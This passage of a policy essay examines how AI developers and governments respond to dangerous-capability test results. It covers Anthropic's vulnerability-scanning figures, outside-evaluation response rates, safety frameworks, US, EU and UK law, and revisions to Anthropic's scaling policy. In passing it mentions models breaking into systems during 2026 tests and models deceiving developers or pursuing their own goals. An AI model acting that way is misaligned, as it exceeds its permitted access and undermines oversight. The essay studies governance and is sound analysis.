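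In its *Project Glasswing* (2026) update of May 22, Anthropic wrote that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough for a general release of such models. On June 9, it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public. Its announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, described safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. The dates alone don't show whether Anthropic had finished work that was already well advanced in May or had accepted more risk. eWeek's *Anthropic Mythos Finds 23,019 Vulnerability Candidates as Patching Lags* reported that a US directive forced Anthropic to disable Fable 5 worldwide, at least for a while.

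Anthropic was slower to widen access to Claude Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. In August it offered business customers scans of their own code by the model and launched a $35 million fund for open-source security, according to its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). Customers received the results but could not use the model directly, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026). In October Anthropic introduced three levels of access for security professionals whose credentials it had checked.

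### How many flaws were fixed

Anthropic (2026) publishes running totals from its scans of open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. The table compares Anthropic's November figures with those eWeek reported for May.

| | May 22 | November 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
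| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, drew a much harsher conclusion from the same ledger. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) noted that the ledger marked only 217 of the 37,966 findings as fixed, about 0.6%, and called this "a staggering failure".

That comparison makes the record look worse than it is. The larger number includes every crash or suspicion the models produced, before anyone had checked it. Maintainers also can't fix flaws nobody has reported to them.

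The smaller number is also too low. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, points out that 217 counts only ledger entries marked "fixed", while Anthropic counts 629 reported flaws that maintainers have since patched. Even 629 may miss some, because maintainers often fix a flaw without announcing it, and Anthropic then has to notice the change itself. VulnCheck's search found 442 officially catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic, about twice the number marked fixed.

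The ledger also leaves out repairs that Glasswing partners made to their own products. Mozilla alone fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview.

The record looks better than it is for two other reasons. VulnCheck found several cases in which a patch seemed to come out before Anthropic reported the flaw, so someone else may deserve the credit. Patches also protect only the people who install them.

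The ledger's count of duplicates rose from 2 in September to 1,670 in November. Anthropic defines these duplicates as repeats of its own findings, so they show that it had counted some flaws more than once. It lowered three of its totals in November partly for that reason. VulnCheck also took the rise as a sign that other people were finding the flaws first, but Anthropic's definition doesn't support that reading.

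*Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reported VulnCheck's analysis on November 11. Anthropic had not answered a request for comment on the analysis by then. Anthropic's dashboard offers a partial explanation, which is that people can't check the findings as fast as the models produce them.

Even by Anthropic's figures, nearly 4,500 reported flaws had no known patch in November. The company said in May that serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, but by then maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 it had reported. The average presumably covers only flaws that already had patches, in which case the true delay is longer.

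VulnCheck knew of attackers using only two of the 442 catalogued flaws, and doubted that the rest were of much use to them. Those flaws may well be less dangerous than Anthropic implied. But we would also expect few attacks if private reporting had worked, and victims don't always find out how an attacker got in.

### The load on maintainers

By May several maintainers had told Anthropic that they were badly overstretched, and some had asked it to report flaws more slowly. Rowland had predicted that Bristol's clinics would be similarly overstretched if the city screened everyone. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, notes that in March Anthropic and six other organisations had already funded $12.5 million in grants to help maintainers sort reports and fix flaws.

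Checking was a bottleneck at Anthropic too. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reported in October that the company's staff and contractors had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 possible flaws. The new service, OSS Scanner, sends reports without human review to maintainers who ask for them, which is faster but leaves the checking to the maintainers. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* page says the service is meant for projects that can already keep up with reports of serious flaws.

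The work this creates depends on how many of the reports are correct. In *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (Pogorelec, 2026), Anton Arapov of OpenSSL, which makes widely used encryption software, says Anthropic's reports are as good as those from people and sometimes better. Security testers checked 97 reports of serious flaws from an early version of the scanner. They found 85 met Anthropic's standard for reporting, 11 were real but duplicated other findings, and one was wrong.

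The curl project had a much worse experience. Its maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, said in November that 19 of 34 reports from Anthropic did not describe vulnerabilities and that six described minor ones. The other nine were still undecided.

One likely reason is that curl's developers had already removed most of the serious flaws, so a larger share of any scanner's findings would be false positives. This can't be the whole explanation, because people have examined OpenSSL very closely too. Maintainers may also apply a stricter standard than outside testers, who count a bug as valid even if it affects code that hardly anyone can reach.

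The models also tended to overstate how serious the flaws were. By May, reviewers had checked 1,752 findings that Mythos Preview rated high or critical. About 91% were real flaws, but only 62% deserved the rating. These errors matter when maintainers have time for only the most serious flaws.

Since October 26, curl has accepted reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only in public, because it was receiving too many private ones. Attackers can read those reports as soon as curl's developers can. If more projects do the same, private reporting will become less common.

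### What detection achieved before the fixes

The discovery that Mythos Preview could hack was useful even though no safeguard existed. It led Anthropic to withhold the model from the public and to give selected defenders access about two months before the public could use a model of the same class. It also gave officials a reason to warn banks.

The benefit of that delay depended on how long attackers had to wait for a comparable model and how much defenders fixed in the meantime. Defenders had roughly seven or eight months after the April announcement, because by December attackers could download a comparable model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. In that time defenders fixed hundreds of open-source flaws and an unknown number in partners' products, but left thousands of reported flaws open. Attackers can now search for those flaws with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which nobody can withdraw.

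Finding the flaws did not protect users until someone wrote patches and the users installed them. Before then, it let Anthropic warn the right maintainers privately and prioritize the worst flaws. It also left the company with a list of unpatched flaws that would be very valuable to a thief. By May, Anthropic had 827 confirmed serious flaws that it had not yet reported. Finding more at that point probably helped less than paying people to check and repair the ones it had, unless the new flaws were much worse.

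It is still uncertain how much harm Anthropic's caution prevented. GPT-5.5 was only a few months behind on Epoch AI's measure, and its release did not lead to a catastrophe. A general release of Mythos Preview in April might also have passed without disaster, or its remaining lead over GPT-5.5 in exploitation might have been enough to cause one.

The warning was also unusually likely to help, because Anthropic controlled the weights and could afford to subsidise defenders, many of whom could repair their own software. An outside tester who finds a biological hazard in an open-weight model would have none of these advantages. Anthropic's warning also advertised how capable its model was. A developer that could only lose customers by disclosing a bad result might well have kept quiet.

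## How developers and governments have responded to findings

Anthropic acted on a danger that its staff had found in its own model. A developer can more easily ignore a danger that outsiders find. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, by Stephen Casper and three colleagues, tried to measure how often developers respond to outside findings. Published in November 2026, it covers 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 separate findings about leading models.

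The researchers classed 211 of these as adverse, meaning they were test results about an identifiable model or developer that might show a credible hazard by the standards of developers' own safety frameworks. Of those 211, 179 also met the researchers' preset criteria for significant risk.

The researchers then checked how the company had responded. A response counted only if it was a specific mitigation proportionate to the risk, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. The company also had to announce it publicly and say which finding prompted it. The researchers found no such response for 154 of the 179 findings (86%).

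Governments did little more. The researchers found some sign that policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case involved binding action.

### What the 86% leaves out

In the 14% response rate, a developer that quietly fixes a problem counts as not having responded. The true rate is therefore probably higher, but nobody knows by how much. A developer may keep quiet to avoid embarrassment, or because announcing the fix would alert attackers to a trick that still works on other models. Counts of the flaws patched after Anthropic's scans had the same weakness.

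It is also hard to tell what caused a change. AISI and CAISI reported that Kimi K3 lacked safeguards against hacking, and Moonshot removed cyber-related material from the training of its next model. Moonshot may have been responding to the agencies, or it may have already planned the change. The study would count the change only if Moonshot had credited the agencies' finding, so it could miss a real response. It could also count a change that a company credited to an outside report but was going to make anyway.

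Developers and governments also had little time to respond to the most recent findings, because the study came out less than four months after the earliest reports of August 2026.

The study covers only outside findings, but most testing is internal. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* mapped 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards, the documents that developers publish about their models, and found that 68% were internal. Developers may well act more often on their own results, which they usually get before release. For example, the study would miss Anthropic's decision to withhold Claude Mythos Preview.

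The 86% figure is hard to apply to detection-only testing, mainly because it combines findings that had an available safeguard with findings that didn't. A model that lacks filters its competitors already use is a very different problem from a hacking ability that nobody knows how to remove. If most of the 179 findings had no available safeguard, the companies may have been silent only because they had no fix to announce.

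A rough calculation suggests that a lack of technical safeguards can't fully explain the low response rate. Suppose, generously to the companies, that 100 of the 179 findings had no technical safeguard and that companies responded to none of them. All 25 documented responses would then belong to the other 79 findings, so companies would have publicly responded to 32% of the problems they could fix.

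Restricting access also counts as a response, so only developers that had already published their weights had no way to respond for that model.

The study therefore gives good evidence that outsiders usually can't see whether a warning changed anything, but weaker evidence that warnings are useless. This lack of visibility is a serious problem in itself, because evaluators can't learn which tests are worth repeating if nobody can tell which findings led to action.

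### What other industries do after a finding

Researchers at the Belfer Center compared AI evaluators with oversight bodies in food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. They concluded that AI companies would respond to findings more consistently if formal rules covered access, responses, repairs, checks on those repairs and follow-up.

Unlike AI evaluators, some regulators in other industries have the authority to force a company to act. The US drug regulator can refuse to approve a drug, and the nuclear regulator can order a reactor to shut down.

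The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes and other accidents, may be a more useful model. It can't order anyone to adopt its safety recommendations, but when it sends one to the transportation secretary, the secretary must by law reply in writing within 90 days and explain any refusal to adopt it.

A similar duty to reply would suit findings with no known fix, because a company can reply without one. It could say that it knows of no safeguard and explain why it intends to release the model anyway. It would also have to disclose any unannounced fixes, at least to a government institute if publishing them would help attackers. The burden seems manageable, since the study's 179 significant findings came out over 42 months, or about four a month for the whole industry.

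Someone would still have to check that the replies were true. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that outsiders cannot reliably judge developers' safety claims, and that AI gets less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or the food supply.

This may be starting to change. Stan (2026) reported on December 6 in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the companies had agreed to hire external safety auditors by the end of the month. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX also set dates in January for control standards and board reviews. Auditors could confirm that a company had fixed a problem. But the companies will choose and pay them, so they may hesitate to report that a company has ignored one.

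### How well safety frameworks predict decisions

If a developer's safety framework already set out how it would respond to a finding, outsiders would have less need to wait for a reply. In December 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* graded the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria taken largely from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. Scores ranged from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18%.

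The graders, who work for the non-profit SaferAI, had a particular chain of commitments in mind:

1. The company states how much risk it will accept, in terms of how likely a harm is and how bad.
2. It chooses a measurable sign of danger, such as a test score.
3. It sets a measurable standard that its safeguards must meet once a model reaches that score.
4. If it can't meet the standard, it pauses development or release until it can.

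The frameworks were vague about the fourth commitment, which is the one that matters when no fix exists. Most used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development, and they left unclear who would make the final decision or could veto it. Companies also tended to promise to develop mitigations instead of naming them in advance. For the risk of losing control of an AI system, they mostly described open research questions.

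Several companies measured a model's risk relative to what competitors had released. This is reasonable when attackers can already get the same help elsewhere, but if every company does this, each release makes the next one easier to justify.

No company scored above 25% for defining how much risk it would accept. Without that definition, two people could read the same framework and test result and disagree about whether the company had kept its commitments.

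The grades assess written policies, and a company with a vague policy may still make good decisions. The graders admit that some of their scoring was subjective, and they compared a young industry with ones that have decades of experience. However, a company that matched the best of the twelve frameworks on each point would have scored 54%, three times the median, so companies could already have promised a good deal more than they did.

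Newer safety frameworks are more complete but not much stricter. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that five leading developers had published or updated their frameworks as legal deadlines approached, but that these still had "weak teeth". Some lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who makes decisions. By then Anthropic, which had scored highest in 2025, had dropped its commitment to pause.

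### Duties to report

Governments have begun to write these frameworks into law, but most of the new duties concern what a developer must disclose.

| Law | What the developer must do | What officials can do |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publish a framework and risk assessments, and report serious incidents within 15 days | Seek fines of up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 1, 2027 | Much the same, but report incidents within 72 hours | Take developers to court |
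| The EU's AI Act and code of practice | Give officials a framework and keep risks at a level it has justified as acceptable | Demand mitigations, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model |

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, explains the thinking behind SB 53. Lawmakers may choose bad rules if they act before they understand the risks, but people may get hurt if they wait. The law therefore lets companies design their own precautions, requires them to disclose the evidence, and gives officials ways to check it. The evidence is meant to inform later policies, so collecting it can be worthwhile before anyone has a fix, as with Wilson and Jungner's surveys.

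A developer in California that finds a dangerous capability it can't remove must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessment if it releases the model. If it only uses the model internally, it sends a summary to the state's emergency services office. In both cases, the law gives officials no power to block the model because of the result.

New York requires the same frameworks and transparency reports as California, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The reports must include the results of the developer's risk assessments and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. New York's shorter deadline for reporting incidents is one of the main differences, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

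A bad test result doesn't trigger those deadlines, because they apply to critical safety incidents. These include a loss of control that causes death or injury, but not the discovery that one could happen. Both states also count a model's deception of its developer only when it happens outside an evaluation. This exception is sensible, because developers would otherwise have to report every test designed to provoke deception. But it means that officials can learn of a hazard quickly only after something has gone wrong. Even the break-ins by Anthropic's models during tests in 2026 might not have qualified, because nobody was hurt.

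Incident reports in New York can be brief. According to IRMI, an insurance research company, they must give the date, the reasons the event qualifies as an incident, a short description, and whether the event involved internal use of the model. People harmed by a model can't sue under the state's act. The law firm Davis Polk notes that the state's attorney general and a new office in its financial services department enforce the act.

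Under SB 53, a developer can be fined for breaking its own promises, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* points out that what counts as a violation is still legally unclear. A developer that promised to withhold any model above a certain score could presumably be fined for releasing one, but if it had only promised to "consider" withholding the model, it would be much harder to show that it broke its promise. The law may therefore reward companies for promising less, and a $1 million fine is small for a company about to release a leading model.

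### European powers

Developers can show that they comply with the European Union's AI Act by following its code of practice. Under the code, developers decide whether a model's risks are acceptable before they proceed. If they are not, the developer must reduce the risks, or restrict or withhold the model. The code therefore covers cases where no safeguard exists, although developers have a large say in what counts as acceptable.

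The European Commission can also act on its own. Article 93 of the AI Act lets it ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and it can fine a developer that refuses. To use this power well, officials need reliable evidence about what models can do. The code is weaker here because, as Charnock and colleagues point out, it doesn't define outside evaluators' access.

For an open-weight model, a recall order can remove the official download page but not the copies people have already made.

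### A British power to stop

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) is one of the strongest government testing institutes, but Britain has no law on leading AI models. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee objected to this combination in *Guardrails for growth*, published on November 18, 2026. The committee stressed that AISI is not a regulator. Voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee that companies will give AISI access before release or that they will act when its assessment is less favorable than their own.

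The committee listed ten gaps in British policy. Several of them affect what happens after a test finds a hazard:

- Nobody has defined which risks are acceptable.
- AISI has no legal right to test a model.
- Developers don't have to produce evidence of safety before release.
- The government has no power to restrict or halt a model's deployment.
- Safeguards for releases that can't be reversed are too weak.

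The committee thought that the government, rather than companies, should decide what risks are acceptable and be accountable to Parliament for those decisions. Its recommendations include a power to stop deployment and stronger safeguards before an irreversible release.

It makes sense to treat irreversible releases separately, because officials can't undo one after allowing it. They need the evidence earlier, with time to read it, and should probably demand more of it. The assessment of Kimi K3 came four days before the planned release of its weights, which would have left officials very little time to reach a decision that could survive a legal challenge.

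The government has not committed to a specific intervention. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, wrote to the committee's chair in September that ministers were keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration", but did not say which interventions these were (Narayan, 2026).

A finding can get attention quickly without leading to a decision. On November 29, AISI wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham, warning that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that this seemed to be speeding up development. How far this would go was highly uncertain, and the letter was not about a flaw that anyone could patch. The next day, according to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, published by the committee's chair (Byrne, 2026), the prime minister read parts of the letter to MPs, promised to publish it that afternoon, and called for "a new conversation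 about AI". Few of the outside findings in the Belfer Center's study can have reached a head of government within a day, but the conversation he called for would not oblige any company to do anything.

### Microsoft's proposal for legal limits

Some companies now want governments to have more power. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can’t Wait* (December 2026) called for mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release. Microsoft also wants legislators to decide in advance what officials may do about a bad result. Officials would first ask for more information and tests, and could then require safeguards, monitoring or conditions on release. If these were not enough, they could restrict a developer's access to computing power or place the technology under stronger public control.

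Constantin (2026), in *Microsoft says ‘AI is slipping beyond our control’, seeks a safety law*, reports that under Microsoft's plan officials could halt releases by mid-2027, and companies could not build AI to break encryption. In its own summary, Microsoft is more cautious about banning capabilities and proposes a discussion of "whether the most dangerous AI capabilities should be placed off-limits".

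Unlike a power to halt a release, a legal limit on a capability could apply before a developer releases anything. This would be useful for hazards that arise during development, such as AI that improves itself without human oversight. But it could also discourage testing, because if merely having a capability were illegal, a developer that tested for it might find that it had broken the law. Lawmakers could avoid this by requiring the tests and protecting developers that promptly report a result and stop.

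Microsoft has an interest in these rules because the strongest public models come from other companies, which would at first face most of the mandatory testing at the frontier. That doesn't make the proposal wrong, and Microsoft would face the same tests if its own models caught up.

### When a power to stop is worth having

Officials' power to block a release matters most when a developer would otherwise release a dangerous model regardless of the test result. In the earlier example, where a model had a 10% chance of being dangerous, the public would gain about 15 units if officials could make such a developer withhold it after a positive result.

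If only 1% of models are dangerous, the same policy gains just 0.6 units, and officials would stop about 12 harmless models for each dangerous one. This is a good argument for graduated powers like those Microsoft suggests, which let officials order a second test or a limited release before they halt a model.

A government's power to stop a model also applies only within its own borders. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee acknowledged that most of the best models come from firms based in the United States and China, beyond Britain's legal reach. A British law could keep a model off the British market, but it could not have prevented Moonshot from publishing the weights of Kimi K3, or attackers from using them against British companies.

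### Acting on a finding after release

If a dangerous model is already public and nobody can fix it, governments can still act on the systems and supplies an attacker would need. Microsoft recommends using the time between a frontier breakthrough and its wider spread to repair software faster, strengthen critical infrastructure and give defenders better tools. For biology, it suggests that suppliers more carefully check their customers and the DNA sequences those customers order. Companies that rent out large amounts of computing power could also verify their customers' identities.

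Officials may be able to respond to many findings without new AI laws. British financial regulators had no authority over Claude Mythos Preview, but they told the banks they supervise to prepare for attacks it might assist. A health or energy regulator could likewise warn the organizations it supervises about a finding on an open-weight model, and could require improvements where its existing powers allow. A warning alone would do less for small companies that no regulator supervises, which would probably also need money or technical help.

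## Policies that tie test results to required safeguards

Several AI companies had tried to decide in advance what should follow a bad test result before Microsoft asked legislators to do so. They made conditional commitments that if a model has capability X, safeguard Y must be in place before they develop the model further or release it. Anthropic (2026) made this the central principle of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the safety framework it first published in September 2023.

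Doctors who follow Wilson and Jungner's criteria don't screen for a disease until they can treat it. Under a conditional commitment, a developer tests for dangerous capabilities even when no safeguard exists. If the test found such a capability, the developer would hold the model back until someone found a safeguard.

### What the commitment achieved

Karnofsky helped develop the idea with METR in 2023, before he joined Anthropic. His best example of its success is the company's protection against jailbreaks that could help someone make biological weapons. Anthropic's policy required strong protection once a model might give amateurs serious help with making such weapons. Largely for that reason, its researchers prioritized classifiers, which are separate AI models that read questions and answers and block the dangerous ones.

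Anthropic had to invent the classifiers, and its engineers had to build them into the product and keep them fast and cheap to run. Other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests the classifiers blocked, decide who deserved an exemption, and make sure that partners selling access to the models ran the same filters. These people had different managers and other priorities. Karnofsky thinks they cooperated because the company had publicly declared the goal and put a named officer in charge of it, and that Anthropic would not have reached the same level of protection otherwise. He is unsure whether it was worth the effort.

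Karnofsky is less positive about the policy's effect on security. It led Anthropic to limit how fast data can leave its systems, which makes a model's weights harder to steal because the file is very large. He considers this a reasonable bet, but worries that it took attention away from many small, dull improvements that would have protected the company against more kinds of attack.

This is one insider's judgement, and nobody knows what Anthropic would have done without the policy. The judgement is still plausible because the required safeguards were difficult but possible to build.

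### When the safeguard is out of reach

Anthropic had left the policy's higher levels largely undefined, but staff generally understood that these would require protecting the weights from hackers working for governments. Anthropic cites the research organisation RAND, which judged its own strictest security standard "currently not possible" to meet. The company's leaders thought their models might well cross the relevant capability thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no realistic way to be ready by then except to pause development, perhaps for years, or to restrict the models so tightly that the effect would be similar.

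He reports that this put enormous pressure on the company's assessments. Staff knew that declaring a threshold crossed could badly damage Anthropic, and they doubted that a pause by one company would do the public much good. They therefore had a strong reason to conclude that the models lacked the capability, or that the safeguards were on track. The argument can be set out as follows:

1. The company must pause if its model has the capability and the safeguard is missing.
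2. The company can't build the safeguard in time.
3. A pause would hurt the company badly while its competitors carried on.
4. The company itself decides whether the model has the capability.
5. The evidence is ambiguous enough to make a denial defensible.
6. So the company has a strong incentive to deny the capability.

The result a company announces from the same test can depend on which safeguard the announcement would trigger, even if nobody lies. Suppose a company would lose 10 units, through lawsuits and damage to its reputation, by denying a capability that its model has. If it would lose 1 unit because declaring the capability requires adding a filter, it should declare once it thinks the chance that the model has the capability is above 10%. If it would lose 9 units because declaring requires a pause, it will wait until it is 90% sure. If it would lose 12 units from the pause, it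 will never declare.

This may help explain why Anthropic was able to be cautious in May 2025, when it already had the safeguards it activated. The same uncertainty at a higher threshold would have pushed it toward less caution.

Karnofsky doesn't believe Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions under this pressure. His evidence deserves some weight because it embarrasses his employer, but he was also arguing for ending the commitment. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, published by the research group GovAI, Williams and Freund accept that the old policy rewarded the company for not declaring that it had reached a threshold.

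In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research. It acknowledged that ruling this out was becoming harder and required judgements "more subjective than we would like". If the model had crossed the threshold, Anthropic would have had to explain in writing how it had dealt with the risk that the model might pursue goals of its own. Anthropic published a report on the model's sabotage risk anyway, so the public learned more than it would have from a statement that the threshold had not been crossed.

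A company under pressure to meet a required safeguard can also change the requirement. On May 14, 2025, the same month it activated its stronger safeguards, Anthropic stopped requiring its security to prevent sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains that the danger came mainly from large numbers of users getting past the filters, and that few employees could steal a model. Those reasons may be right, but a company facing a deadline is badly placed to judge them.

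### Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy

Anthropic rewrote the policy on February 24, 2026. Version 3.0 no longer implies that the company will pause whenever it can't keep risks acceptably low. Anthropic argues that if careful developers stop while others continue, those with the weakest protections "would set the pace". The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Four updates followed. The latest, version 3.4, took effect on July 8 and was still current in early December. The table gives three of its thresholds in shortened form.

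| If a model can | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep its present filters and security, or better | Make a strong case that individuals and small teams are not much more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Replace the rare experts needed to create new ones | Extend similar protection to more uses, and advise governments on detecting the threat | Make the same case for well-funded groups, probably with much stronger security |
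| Automate AI research, or double the pace of AI progress | Pursue ambitious security research, log and monitor its AI development, and test its models' behaviour | Make a strong case that even government hackers, malicious staff and the models themselves are unlikely to cause a catastrophe |

The two right-hand columns are similar in the first row but very different in the last. The company expects to meet its industry recommendation for known weapons, but doesn't promise to do so for automated research, where the safeguards may not exist.

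Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. In the first, it has a highly capable model, or will soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. In the second, every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for its safety, and Anthropic will wait until it can make an equally strong case. Neither promise applies when a careless competitor is close behind, which seems the most likely situation.

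In place of the pause, Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months. The report has to state how much risk remains after safeguards, even if competitors' models pose the same risk, and explain why the company thinks the benefits justify it. If an evaluation finds a hazard for which Anthropic has no adequate safeguard, the company can say so without obliging itself to pause. Karnofsky expects this to make it easier for staff to be honest. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August lists ways its reassuring conclusions could be wrong, such as models having stronger hidden abilities than the company believes.

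Anthropic also publishes a roadmap of safety goals that it calls ambitious but achievable. Missing one would be embarrassing but would not delay a model. One goal was to build a method for finding jailbreaks in its biological and chemical filters that was at least as good as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company met this goal in October 2026, almost three months early. Voluntary goals can evidently get work done. But Anthropic chose this one because it seemed feasible, and graded the result itself, so this success is weak evidence that such goals would produce safeguards nobody knows how to build.

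### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

*We read every lab's safety plan so you don't have to* (2025) found that OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks had much the same structure as Anthropic's. The 2025 versions of both frameworks made release conditional on safeguards. OpenAI required safeguards before deploying a model with "High" capability, and also during development if a model reached "Critical". Once a model crossed a threshold, Google DeepMind required a governance body to approve the case for its safety before general release.

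OpenAI and Google DeepMind also left room to depart from their own rules, depending on what other developers did. OpenAI could relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, as long as it announced the change and judged that overall risk would not rise meaningfully. Google DeepMind warned that whether it followed its own protocols might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones. Several leading developers revised their frameworks in 2026, so these rules may have changed.

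Anthropic's old policy had a similar exception. If a competitor was about to cross a threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic could lower its own, as long as it admitted the risk and pressed the US government to act. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic used to start with strong safeguards and could weaken them if others were careless, but it now starts with weaker ones and will strengthen them if others do the same or if it has a clear lead.

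### A broken promise

Many people had understood the pause as a firm promise, and *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, collects examples. The Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger told a critic that the conditions for a pause were "very clear" and that anyone who missed them could not have read the policy. He later replied that he had meant only that the text was clear, not that it would never change. Oliver Habryka, a longstanding critic of the company, says employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound Anthropic.

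Anthropic benefited from the impression that its commitments were firm, because it reassured critics and people deciding whether to work there. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who supports the new version, conceded that the company and many of its staff had made the commitments sound much more ironclad than they were, and called this "pretty poor judgement".

Mowshowitz and Habryka don't think Anthropic should have kept an unworkable promise just because it had made it. Mowshowitz credits the company with changing the policy openly and before a threshold forced it to, but he complains that people will now discount whatever it promises next. This matters for dangerous capability evaluations because a conditional commitment works partly by letting outsiders, including competitors, predict what a bad result will lead to. They can't predict that if the company can rewrite the condition when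 it becomes inconvenient.

The defenders' best answer is that the promise would have failed anyway. Williams and Freund say Anthropic could have kept the commitment and paused, kept it and used the exception, or dropped it and explained why. They think using the exception would have tempted the company to understate how much risk it was adding, and they prefer dropping the commitment to keeping one the company would not honour.

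### Honest reports without consequences

Williams and Freund still worry that, without the commitment, Anthropic is more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. Releasing a model in breach of a public promise would have caused an outcry, and a pause would have been a convincing warning to governments. They doubt that admitting high risk in a report while justifying release would have the same effect. They also fear that other companies will copy the weaker commitments but leave out the new reports.

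Chris Painter of METR, whom Mowshowitz quotes, has a related concern that without a threshold that triggers a halt, danger may rise slowly with no single moment that sets off an alarm.

An accurate report does little good if nobody acts on it, and the Belfer Center's study suggests that developers seldom respond publicly to outside findings. But if a strict policy pressures a company into denying a real hazard, the company won't pause, and the public gets no warning and may be falsely reassured. The choice between the two kinds of policy therefore depends on how often a company under a strict policy would admit the capability and stop.

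Suppose a pause is worth 10 units to the public, an honest warning is worth 2, and a false denial does 1 unit of harm. Under the looser policy, the company always warns and never pauses, so the public gets 2. Under the strict policy, the company either admits the capability and pauses, for a total of 12, or denies it, for −1. If it admits the capability with probability q, the strict policy is better when:

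12q − (1 − q) > 2

This holds if q is above about 23%. A strict policy can therefore be worth having even if companies usually evade it, provided a pause does a lot of good. If competitors quickly filled the gap and the pause were worth only 2 units, q would have to exceed 60%.

Karnofsky rejects the strict policy because he didn't expect it to make any leading company pause significantly, and because he thought a pause by Anthropic alone would mostly encourage its competitors. Critics who think a pause could have changed governments' minds value it more highly. The numbers can't settle that disagreement, but they show that frequent cheating alone wouldn't justify dropping the promise.

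### A pause that no promise required

Although it had dropped the commitment nine months earlier, Anthropic stopped the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up, Eadicicco (2026) reported on November 30, 2026, in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had announced the pause in an essay. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes the company's recent steps as voluntary and unilateral.

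This pause counts against the view that no company would hold back alone, which both Karnofsky and many of his critics found plausible. Mowshowitz had promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for a long time in a way that really hurt the company. It is too early to know whether this one will qualify. The pause applies to general release, and Amodei still considers stopping development "both infeasible and undesirable".

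A voluntary pause also gives staff less reason to fear any particular test score, because no threshold automatically triggers it. The disadvantage is that the company can end the pause as freely as it began it.

### Weakening the incentive to deny

Anthropic dealt with the incentive for denial by removing the obligation to pause. Other remedies would keep some obligation but change the conditions that make denial attractive.

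**Someone else could judge the result.** Under Anthropic's current policy, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company's mission, must also approve that decision if the case for going ahead relies heavily on competitors' models being equally risky. But the people who would be held responsible for a lost product launch still have a lot of influence over whether the test is judged positive.

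The policy's rules for external reviewers are stricter. They may have no financial interest in Anthropic and no close personal ties to its staff, and their income shouldn't depend entirely on companies like it. They see a nearly complete report and publish their disagreements. But Anthropic is required to use them only if a model can automate AI research and the public report leaves out important information, or if the trust asks for a review. They comment on the company's decision but can't block it.

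Amodei wants every leading company to have embedded evaluators, outsiders with access like an employee's, and says Anthropic has begun working with some. These evaluators could notice if staff dropped a worrying test or tried less hard to elicit a capability. A reviewer who reads only the final report would probably miss this.

Outside evaluators may raise too many false alarms if they lose nothing from a delay, or underreport dangers if they need the company's permission to return. A sensible policy would let them decide only whether the model has the capability, and leave the response to people who must also weigh the benefits of release, such as the board or a regulator. Evaluators should be free to publish their findings whatever the response.

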